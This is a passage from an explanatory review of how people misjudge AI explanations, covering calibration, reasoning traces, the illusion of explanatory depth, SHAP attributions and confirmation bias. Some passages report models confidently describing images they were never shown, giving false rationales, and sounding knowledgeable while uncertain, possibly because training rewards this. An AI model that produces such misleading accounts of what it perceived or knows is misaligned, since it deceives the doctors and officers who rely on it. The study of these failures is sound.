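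The higher rating for shapes may be justified, because the systems could still process shapes and the explanations may have given people a fair reason to think so. The colour rating is better evidence of an illusion, because the systems had no colour to recognise. When asked about the season in a summer scene, one system answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had presumably guessed that the trees were green because trees usually are. A participant who took the explanation at face value could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the system could see green.

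These were small systems, but far more capable models do something similar. *MIRAGE*, a study from March 2026, reports that leading models readily write detailed descriptions and long reasoning, including medical findings, about images that nobody gave them. In the most extreme case, a model came first on a standard test of questions about chest X-rays without access to any X-rays. A doctor who read such a description could not tell from the text that the model had seen no image.

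### Length and a confident tone

People may also use length as a shortcut, assuming that someone with more to say knows more. A confident tone influences readers more directly, because they take "I am sure" as a report of how certain the speaker is. Researchers can measure how well readers judge a language model's certainty only if they know how certain the model was.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this by comparing the probability a model gave to its answer with people's confidence in that answer. They used three models from 2022 to 2024 and 301 participants, who read the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

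*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. The researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose people give half of the answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of those are right, and they give the other half a 50% chance, but only 40% of those are right. The calibration error is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.20. In the study, people's calibration error was much larger than the models', and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were overconfident. People who thought they knew the topic did no better than everyone else. With GPT-3.5, the error was about 0.29 for both groups.

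*Discrimination* measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, expressed as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal numbers therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

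In a second experiment, the researchers varied tone and length separately. Each response began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and included a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Each step up in expressed certainty raised people's confidence, with very strong evidence for all three models. The wording did not depend on the model's own probability, so people were responding to a tone that carried no information.

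People were also more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after a statement of certainty alone. But their discrimination did not improve. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without explanations, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference.

The long texts in the experiment made people more confident without helping them recognise errors. These texts also contained more arguments, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of word count. Padding a text with repetitions might have less effect.

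### Added detail and the logic of rules

Detail can also lead readers to misjudge probability. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*. People make this mistake because the added detail makes the description a better story.

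*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2021) considers how this and other biases could affect people who read rules learned by AI systems. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Of these, 400 had an income below €40,000, and 120 of the 400 defaulted. One hundred of the 400 also had three dependents, and 25 of that smaller group defaulted.

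| Description | Borrowers who match it | Of these, defaulted | Chance that a random borrower matches it and defaulted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 400 | 120 (30%) | 12% |
| Low income and three dependents | 100 | 25 (25%) | 2.5% |

The second description can't be more likely than the first, because the 25 defaults are among the 120. A loan officer may still find it easier to picture a default in the second, since a modest income and a large family suggest money trouble.

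Preferring the longer rule is sometimes correct. If 50 of the 100 borrowers with three dependents had defaulted, the officer would be right to give the longer rule more weight for a borrower it covers. Adding a condition can raise or lower the default rate, but it can never increase the number of people who meet all the conditions. A display should show both the rate and the number of people, preferably as counts such as "25 of 100", because people commit the conjunction fallacy less often when they think about numbers of cases.

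Readers can also misread logical words such as "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, so an officer could read a rule about "applicants with unpaid debts and applicants with court judgments" as covering anyone with either, even if the system requires both. If 80 applicants have debts, 50 have judgments and 30 have both, the rule covers 30 people, but the officer thinks it covers 100. Writing "applicants who have both" would prevent this.

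People also reverse rules. If 150 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, then 80% of those who defaulted had a low income, but only 30% of those with a low income defaulted. An officer who mistakes the first figure for the second will greatly overestimate the risk that a low-income borrower will default.

Kliegr and colleagues took most of their evidence from general psychology and call for experiments with AI rules, so it remains uncertain how often users make these mistakes. But the arithmetic also applies to long rationales. If each statement in a rationale has a 95% chance of being true, and the statements are independent, a text with five statements has a 77% chance of being entirely true and one with fifteen has a 46% chance. Readers who trust a longer text more are therefore trusting one that is more likely to contain an error, although the error may not make the final answer wrong.

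### Steps that readers connect wrongly

A reasoning trace looks like a record of someone thinking, with steps, doubts and corrections. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its answers showed, at least partly faithfully, how it had reached them, and the step-by-step format gave four of the nine this impression. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea.

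Even if a reasoning trace is faithful to the model, people may not understand how its steps depend on each other. *Beware the Rationalization Trap* argues that readers bring to an explanation a mental model of language formed by their education and experience. When people read a proof or a story, they use that knowledge to work out which sentence leads to which, and they may do the same with a trace.

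Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether this works. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve simple maths problems and split the traces into sentences. Then they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and let the model write the next step again. A later step sₜ depends on an earlier sentence s꜀ if the deletion changes its meaning:

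M(question, all earlier sentences) ≠ M(question, all earlier sentences except s꜀)

Here M is the next sentence the model writes. The researchers switched off randomness in the models' output so that only the deletion could cause a change.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a reasoning trace up to a certain step and had to pick which one of four earlier sentences the step depended on. As a hint, they also saw how the step would have begun without the correct sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, nor did a background in science or frequent use of AI.

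In one reasoning trace, a model worked out the price of 16 glasses, with every second glass discounted. After reaching $64, it wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants looked for a reason to doubt the calculation and thought the model's question depended on the sentence that calculated the discounted price. It actually depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see," which have no mathematical content. Without them, the model went straight on to state the total.

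Agreement among readers was also a poor guide. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on those from Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B score is below chance, which suggests that sentences with an obvious logical connection distracted participants from the correct one.

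However, a sentence can fail the deletion test even if the model used the information in it. In a problem about sheep, one step multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get the number in Charleston. Most participants chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. This answer was marked wrong because deleting the sentence changed nothing, but the same fact also appeared in the question and later in the trace. The model may well have used that fact, in which case these participants identified the right information and were wrong only about which sentence mattered.

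The low scores show that people cannot tell by reading which sentences affected the result, though they don't prove that people misunderstand how the models solve such problems. If a loan officer finds a brief, casual mention of the applicant's neighbourhood in a trace, that wording is no evidence that the mention had little influence. To find out, someone would have to remove it and run the model again.

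### When fluency is a good sign

Trusting fluent, detailed answers often works with people, because someone who doesn't understand mortgages will usually hesitate, stay vague or get tangled up when explaining them. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about other people's grammar. We would expect this friend to be good at constructing sentences too, and people make the same kind of inference about language models.

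Fluency is a useful sign that an answer is right only if right answers are fluent much more often than wrong ones. Imagine a colleague who is right half the time and sounds fluent in 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 are fluent and right and 15 are fluent and wrong, so a fluent answer is right 73% of the time. Now imagine a language model that is also right half the time but sounds fluent in 98% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones. Its fluent answers are right 50.3% of the time, so the reader learns almost nothing from their fluency.

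Fluency can still help people compare systems, since a model that writes incoherently is probably bad at other things too. But it does not help them tell a fluent model's right answers from its wrong ones. Misplaced trust does less harm when the model is more accurate, because fewer of its answers are wrong, but greater accuracy does not make the wrong ones easier to recognise.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound convincing even when they assign their answers a low probability. The first is that developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so training rewards answers that look knowledgeable even when the model lacks the knowledge. The second is that a model writes its explanation after committing to an answer, and so produces text that fits it. They did not test either hypothesis directly.

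Detail is more likely to be useful than fluency because readers can check it. People could use the population figures for Brazil to reject the wrong answer if they did the division. Sources help for the same reason.

Developers can also make tone informative again by tying it to the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the existing ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. In those ratings, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy much better, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

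However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most knew too little about the topics to find a better answer, even when the wording correctly indicated that the model's answer was doubtful. A loan officer who reads "I am not sure the income is up to date" can act on the warning by checking the employer's letter.

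## The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, a bias called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Psychologists first measured it with everyday objects, and researchers have since looked for it in people who read AI explanations. A well-worded explanation can help a loan officer judge how far to trust one answer and still leave the officer with a false idea of how the system works, which the officer may not notice because of this bias.

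### Rate, explain, rate again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, named the illusion in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the pair's procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote an explanation in which each step had to lead to the next, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

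People rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. The difference was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), according to a later calculation from two of the original studies. People also overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (the plots of films) or procedures (how to cook pasta). The illusion is therefore more specific than general overconfidence.

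Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed:

- People overestimate how much they can recall of what they have seen. Someone who has looked at bicycles all their life has a mental picture of one, and assumes that the picture includes the path of the chain.
- People mistake names for mechanisms. Complex things have parts within parts, and someone who can name the main parts of a lock may feel that they know how it works.
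- An explanation has no obvious end. A person who has named a capital city knows that the answer is complete, but an account of a lock could always go one level deeper.
- People get little practice. They recall facts and follow procedures every day, but they seldom have to explain a mechanism, so they seldom find out that they can't.

An attribution chart seems likely to produce the second and third of these mistakes. It lists every important input with a number for each, but nothing on the screen shows the officer how much of the model's behaviour the chart leaves out.

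Psychologists have not agreed on what causes the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor note that the usual account, in which people mistake a rough theory for a detailed one, does not explain why the illusion is larger for some topics. Graduates, for example, overestimate how well they can explain subjects from their own field, but not how well they can explain Wi-Fi. Perhaps people's ratings partly reflect what they think they ought to know. The same researchers had earlier found a larger illusion for historical topics that seemed more socially desirable to understand. Their 2024 experiment with 255 students did not replicate this result, and a memory task meant to prevent careful thinking had no direct effect on the illusion either. If expectations do matter, a loan officer whose job is to understand the score would be more prone to the illusion than the applicant, but nobody seems to have tested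 this.

### What a lower rating means

Someone who struggles to explain a zipper and then lowers their rating of their own understanding from 5 to 3 may be applying a stricter standard without revising their view of what they know. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the 5 was wrong. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one phenomenon also exposes the illusion for an unrelated one. This result is equally consistent with people doubting their knowledge in general after one failed explanation and with people using the scale more strictly.

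People may also interpret the question differently when they rate their understanding a second time. When someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker asks "How does this work?", they want instructions, not an account of radio waves. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. If so, their first rating may accurately reflect how well they can operate the device. But if a loan officer says "I understand the system" and means "I can use the screen", a manager who hears a claim about the model will rely on the officer to catch errors that the officer cannot catch.

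Some ratings could also fall by chance. If researchers select the items people rated highest, some of those ratings will have been high by luck, and later ratings of the same items will tend to be lower whatever happens in between. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises this problem, called regression to the mean, in discussing the related finding that unskilled people overrate their skills.

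Participants were trained with examples, so they are less likely to have changed how they used the scale. They also overestimated their knowledge of facts and procedures by less, which is evidence against the idea that people lower any rating they give twice. But writing out a mechanism is harder and more discouraging than listing capitals, and this could also lower ratings. Researchers would need to test what people know to decide between these explanations.

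### Loan predictions and a test

Chromik and colleagues added such a test when they adapted the procedure to AI. Their participants played private lenders on an invented platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The colour of each cell showed the SHAP value of one feature, red if the feature raised the risk and blue if it lowered it. As in the loan example, the average risk was 32%, and having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's risk by 7 points. Participants could load other requests or enter an imaginary applicant to see what the model would predict.

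On the seven-point scale, level 1 meant being able to name the model's inputs and what it predicts. Level 4 meant understanding which features mattered more than others, and level 7 meant understanding how much each value mattered and how the features might interact.

Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did the study alone online. Only the online group began with a table of predictions without explanations. The table below gives the average rating after each stage.

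| Stage just completed | With a moderator (40) | Online (107) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studying predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Studying predictions with explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation lowered people's average rating of their own understanding only in the moderated group, where 19 of the 40 people rated themselves lower afterwards. Online, 27 of 107 did so, and the average barely moved. Chromik and colleagues think the moderator's presence made people work harder. The moderated group spent more time studying the explanations (9.8 minutes, against 3.8 online) and writing their own (10.9 minutes, against 6.7). But they were also recruited from a university mailing list and knew that someone was watching, which may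 have made them more modest. A lender that asks its officers to type a summary of how the model works cannot count on this to correct their overconfidence.

The test had eight questions. In six of them, people chose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall into, and in the other two they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Someone who guessed would average 6 × ⅕ + 2 × ⅓, or just under 1.9, correct answers. The online group averaged 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85, so people had learned something, but both groups beat guessing by less than one correct answer.

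People remained confident after taking the test, and no one's average rating fell. Once they saw how many answers they had got right, 72 of the 107 online participants lowered their rating.

The low scores are better evidence of an illusion than a drop in ratings would be, but they don't show that the explanations caused most of the illusion. Online participants already rated themselves at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and the rise to 4.75 may partly reflect the extra time they spent with the predictions. No group took the test without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations helped. The test was also demanding, since someone at level 4 could know that credit history matters most and still choose the wrong one of five ranges.

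Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show what they misunderstood. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of other features, then saw an applicant whose case contradicted this. All six noticed that features interact, but they often misjudged how much. Some remembered a striking combination, such as self-employment in a rural area, but missed another feature that had contributed to the same prediction. Others assumed that a feature always shifts the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when this turned out to be false.

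### What an attribution hides

Participants understandably found interactions difficult, because the Shapley calculation divides the joint effect of interacting features between them and gives only each feature's total. Two models that behave very differently can therefore produce the same chart.

Suppose feature A is a second loan and feature B is an irregular income. The table shows the risk two models would each predict.

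| Features present | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| A only | 10% | 30% |
| B only | 10% | 30% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

One applicant has both features, so both models predict 50%. The Shapley value of A is

φ(A) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with A) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in the set S are present. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain A. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before A. For simplicity, "not present" means the applicant does not have the feature, whereas SHAP often averages over other applicants.

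With two features, S is either empty or contains only B. Both fractions equal ½, because 0! × 1! / 2! = 1! × 0! / 2! = ½. The formula becomes

φ(A) = ½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

For Model 1, this gives ½ × (10 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 10) = 20 percentage points. For Model 2, it gives ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 30) = 20. Feature B has the same value as A by symmetry, so both charts start at 10%, add 20 points for each feature and end at 50%.

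If the applicant pays off the second loan, the risk in Model 1 falls by 40 points, to 10%, and a lender with a 15% threshold would approve the application. In Model 2 the risk falls by only 20 points, to 30%, and the lender would still refuse. A third model with the same chart predicts 50% for anyone with at least one of the features, so paying off the loan would not change its prediction.

The missing quantity is the interaction:

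I = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction, I, equals 40 in Model 1, 0 in Model 2 and −40 in Model 3. The Shapley value gives each feature half of it. Removing A from an applicant who has both features lowers the risk by φ(A) + I/2, which is 40, 20 or 0 points. The chart gives φ(A) but not I, so an officer cannot calculate this reduction from the chart. All three charts are faithful and would pass a test of faithfulness. The officer could find the reduction by entering the same applicant without the second loan, as Chromik's participants could.

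### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

An officer who reads the 20 points as the effect of paying off a loan is drawing a conclusion the chart doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people do this with four types of explanation. Their 200 participants saw predictions of disease risk from models simple enough to guarantee that every explanation was faithful to the model. For each explanation, participants judged one statement it settled and one it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, a chart of each factor's overall importance shows whether glucose matters most to the model, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk.

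People correctly judged 85% of the settled statements with a map of how two factors change the prediction, 68% with an importance chart, 53% with counterfactuals, and 50% with the model itself, which was either a decision tree or an equation. They did much worse on the open statements, where the best result was 39%, with counterfactuals. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%. On average, people chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of their eight statements, although it was the right answer to four. People who understood more of what the explanations contained were not reliably better at recognising what the explanations left out.

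Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also more misleading, but the evidence for this is mixed. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than importance charts and read less into them, as the claim predicts. But the model itself was just as hard to understand as the counterfactuals, and people did not do reliably better with it on the open statements than with the two easy types of explanation.

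With both importance charts and the models themselves, people who called a statement true or false when the answer could not be inferred were more confident than people who recognised that it could not. The wording of the options may explain some of this difference, since participants who felt unsure might have chosen "cannot infer" for that reason and then reported low confidence. The difference would still be a problem for a lender, because the loan officers who sounded most certain about what a chart meant would not be the best ones to ask.

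### Asking a chatbot and adding text

A chatbot can also lead people to overestimate their knowledge of the subject they asked about. In the experiment *Overconfidence without Understanding*, one group of university students put four questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which returned answers that the researchers had checked in advance. A second group received the same answers directly, and a third received no answers. All 102 students then predicted how well they could explain the answers to the four questions, wrote their explanations, and rated them.

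The chatbot group had the largest gap between the prediction and the later rating, and wrote less accurate explanations than the students who received the texts directly. Both groups had the same texts, so neither length nor fluency can explain the difference. Perhaps people read less carefully when they have asked for an answer and could ask again. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* similarly suggests that people may feel they "know" whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. The experiment is small for a comparison of three groups, and it concerns how well people understood a topic, not how well they understood the chatbot.

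For *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) recruited 128 people in August 2026 and showed them seven visual explanations of AI models, including a SHAP chart and a heat map of a circuit board. Everyone saw each picture once on its own and once with a text, written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, that explained how to read the picture and what it meant in that case. With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the predictions rose by 0.26 points. The gains were largest for the two pictures that people had felt they understood least.

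Nobody tested whether the participants understood the models better. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have improved understanding or may have created only an illusion of it. The text for the circuit board supports both readings. It correctly warned that the colours showed where the model had found something unusual, not why, which is useful information about the map's scope. It also reported that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system but does not explain how it works.

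The time people spent is also hard to interpret. They spent only about 5% longer on pages with text than on pages without it, even though there was far more to read, and the difference could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text, or the text may have helped them understand the picture faster. In Hong and Roth's small experiment, explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy, so the possibility that people skimmed should be taken seriously until someone repeats the study with a test of understanding.

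### Leaky explanations

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing explanations so that each covers what people are likely to misread in the other. They argue against listing what an explanation leaves out, because every explanation leaves out too much to list and a long list would overwhelm the reader. The two explanations should share some content, such as the same applicant and the same features, or readers will struggle to connect them. An attribution pairs well with a counterfactual, for example. In the case of the second loan, an officer who read the counterfactual "Without the second loan, the predicted risk would be 10%" would know immediately that the lender was using Model 1 and not Model 2.

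Interviews published the following year suggest that the second explanation is not enough. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. In the interview scenario, a model had given "Alex", an applicant for a higher credit limit, a score of 31. Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves that each showed how the score would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same.

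For each explanation, the interviewer asked which features had affected the score most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could do to reach a score of 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions. People read the contents correctly, but when the answer was not there, they rarely noticed. They made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from it:

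- With the attribution, four of the nine assumed that the sign and size of a feature's contribution showed what would happen if the feature changed. One said that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be too low.
- With the counterfactual, seven assumed that the features in the smallest successful change were the most important ones for the current score.
- With the curves, all nine judged importance from the slope or shape. A steep curve shows that changing the feature would have a large effect, but not how much its present value contributed.

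Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, a term from software engineering, where a leaky abstraction hides details that users need to use a tool correctly. An explanation leaks when a reader cannot answer their question without knowing how the explanation was produced. The same chart can be adequate for one question and leaky for another, so neither the chart nor the reader is solely at fault.

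All nine participants assumed that they could add up the effects of changing several features. The researchers may have missed the problem with this too, since the paper counts the question about reaching a score of 50 as answerable from the curves. When features interact, the sum can be badly wrong. In Model 1, the curves for an applicant with both features would show that removing either one lowers the risk by 40 points. Adding the two effects would suggest that removing both takes the risk from 50% to −30%, but the model would predict 10%.

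### Why more explanations did not help

Participants next saw all three explanations together, so the answer to every question was on the screen. Most still relied on the explanation they found most intuitive. One participant had used the curves to judge how important each feature was. When the attribution seemed to agree, they took this as proof that the curves measured importance. Another could not make sense of the attribution and ignored it.

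In the last part of the interview, participants could question a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question. This made the right information easier to find, but often did not correct the earlier mistake. One participant read the attribution and still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another, who had learned that the attribution ranks the features, said they would rather use the curves because these also showed the effect of changes.

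The chatbot had answered their questions without saying what was wrong with their first answers. Someone who believes a steep curve means an important feature can accept a correct ranking from another chart and still keep that belief, because nothing in the ranking contradicts it. Xuan and colleagues compare this with research on learning, which shows that readers give up a misconception more readily when a text states the wrong idea, explains why it is wrong and supplies a better one than when it only presents the correct facts.

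### A chatbot that explains the limits

The Explanation Navigator applies this to AI explanations. It is a chatbot that appears next to an explanation and answers users' questions. It first works out what the user wants to know, then checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why and then shows another explanation that can. For example, if someone looking at the curves asked which feature mattered most, the chatbot would reply that each curve changes one feature and holds the others fixed, so its slope does not measure what the feature contributed to the current score. It would then show an attribution.

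A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies. The researchers wrote down in advance each explanation's purpose, its limits and how the software produces it, so the model does not have to work out the limits itself. Ordinary programs calculate the numbers and draw the charts, which reduces the risk that the chatbot will invent them.

The researchers tested the Navigator online with 316 people. Half saw attributions and half saw curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second group had a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation but offered no alternative. The third group had the full Navigator. Everyone studied two applicants, and people with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each.

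The chatbots then disappeared, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. Four had an answer in the explanation. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

| Support during the study phase | Attribution | Curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
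| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped, and adding a suitable second explanation helped further, by 16 points for attributions (p < .05) and 26 points for curves (p < .001). Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between two explanations makes the limits of the first easier to see. Without a second explanation, people may also return to the only chart they have because they still want an answer.

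For attributions, scores on the questions that had an answer rose from 67.6% with the note to 79.2% with the limits and 80.4% with the full Navigator. This suggests that people in the chatbot groups had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often after hearing many times that an explanation could not answer their question, which should have lowered these scores. The paper's summary figures need some caution, however, because these results imply an overall score of about 72% for attributions with the Navigator, while the paper gives 76.0%.

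People who had only the short note finished in about 10 minutes, compared with about 16 for the two chatbot groups, and did not have to ask questions. They may have done worse partly because they paid less attention. The two chatbot groups spent similar amounts of time and asked similar numbers of questions, so the gains from adding a second explanation are more convincing than the gains over the note.

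No group in the trial received additional explanations without a statement of the limits. The claim that extra explanations alone fail to correct the error therefore rests on the nine interviews, which had no comparison group. A chatbot that only supplied the right chart might have done nearly as well as the Navigator with 50 people, or no better than the short note. Participants also took the test immediately afterwards and made no decisions, so the trial cannot show whether a loan officer would remember the limits a month later or give an applicant better advice.

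Even with the full Navigator, people missed more than a third of the questions that their explanation could not answer. But the trial shows that teaching can reduce the error, and that users give a system many chances to teach them. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions people asked the chatbots, and estimated that 77.5% went beyond the explanation on the screen.

The participants' ratings would have been a poor guide to their understanding. People who had only heard about the limits of an attribution understood it better than people who had received the short note, but rated it as less detailed. Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ reliably between the groups, so a lender that asked only this question would have had no reason to prefer the Navigator.

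## Confirmation bias, anchoring and the course of a conversation

Some participants in the Explanation Navigator interviews kept their first reading of a chart even after another chart had given them the right answer. People usually come to an explanation with a belief about the case, the model or the world. That belief can affect what they look for, what they see and how much weight they give to what they see.

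### Three habits with one name

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviews decades of experiments and uses the term for an unwitting tendency to build a case for what one already believes, so a lawyer who argues one side on purpose does not show it. The term covers at least three habits, and a loan officer who thinks large families are bad risks could have any of them.

*Selective search* means looking mainly for evidence that would fit the belief. In an experiment that Peter Wason published in 1960, people learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and tried to discover it by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and proposed only triplets like 8, 10, 12. The answer was yes every time, because the rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Only a triplet that didn't fit their guess could have shown them that it was too narrow. The officer would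 make the same mistake by pulling the files of large families that defaulted but not of large families that repaid.

*Biased reading* means interpreting the same evidence differently depending on what you already believe. Darley and Gross (1983) showed two groups the same video of a child taking a test. People who thought the child came from a well-off family rated the child's ability above grade level, and those who thought the family was poor rated it below. The officer might read the −7 for three dependents as a penalty.

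*Unequal weighting* means understanding the evidence but holding unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard. The officer might read the −7 correctly but dismiss it as a coding error, while accepting the +5 for income without question. Checking the −7 is sensible, but the officer is biased if they never check the numbers that fit their view.

Behaviour alone often does not show which habit a person is following, or whether they are following one. Wetherick, an early critic of Wason, pointed out in 1962 that someone who proposes 3, 5, 7 may be trying to confirm "numbers increasing by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers", so experimenters need to know what the person had in mind.

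Anchoring differs from all three because the starting point comes from outside the person, who need not believe it. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, recounts the best-known demonstration. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%.

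An order effect occurs when people reach different conclusions from the same evidence depending on the order in which they see it. Peterson and DuCharme (1967) had people watch coloured chips being drawn and judge which of two urns they came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other. The evidence was balanced by the end, but people still leaned towards the urn favoured first. Order effects and confirmation bias can reinforce each other, because early evidence creates a belief that then biases how people interpret later evidence.

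### How far a belief should move

To call a reader biased, a researcher needs to know how far an unbiased reader would have moved. Bayes' rule gives an answer:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that an applicant will repay, or odds of 4 to 1. The officer then reads an explanation that is three times as likely to appear for an applicant who will default as for one who will repay, so the ratio is 1/3. The new odds are 4 × 1/3, or about 1.33 to 1, and the officer's confidence should fall to 57%. An officer who discounts the explanation and treats the ratio as 1/1.5 ends up with odds of 2.67 to 1 and is still 73% sure.

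Equally strong evidence for and against a belief can move it by different numbers of percentage points. An explanation just as strong in the applicant's favour would raise the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. The correct change is 23 points down or 12 points up, so a study that compared only the points could find a bias where there was none, or miss a real one.

The rule also shows why evidence that fits a belief may barely support it. Nickerson describes a tendency to consider how likely the evidence is if the belief is true, but not how likely it is if the belief is false. If 90% of borrowers who repay have a steady job, a loan officer may take a steady job as a strong sign of repayment. But if 85% of those who default have one too, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, and the officer's confidence that the borrower will repay should rise only from 80% to 81%.

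### When doubting the source is reasonable

The officer who stays at 73% may be reasoning soundly. A source that says something improbable may well be wrong, and a perfectly rational reader would take that into account.

Suppose the officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the explanation method works perfectly and a 50% chance that it is broken and points in a random direction. An explanation against the applicant then has a 25% chance of appearing if the applicant will repay and a 75% chance if not. The ratio is again 1/3, so the 57% already accounts for the officer's doubts about the method. An officer who calculates the 57% and then discounts the explanation further because it is surprising counts the same doubt twice.

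However, the officer should trust the method less after this explanation. The chance that it works falls from 50% to 29%, whereas it would have risen to 62% if the explanation had agreed with the officer. The next unfavourable explanation, about another applicant, should therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1/1.8 after a disagreement and 1/4.2 after an agreement. Two officers with opposite beliefs could reasonably form different opinions of the method after reading the same explanation.

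The officer's trust at the start matters too. Someone who gave the method only a 20% chance of working would have been right to use a ratio of 1/1.5 and stay at 73%, so the final number alone doesn't prove bias. To rule out reasonable doubt about the source, experimenters would have to measure participants' beliefs and their trust in the source before showing them anything, and tell them truthfully how accurate the source is. They would then give participants equally strong explanations for and against their beliefs and compare the changes in odds. Ideally, they would also randomly assign which belief each participant is led to form, because people who already disagree usually know different things.

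### Explanations that strengthen what people already think

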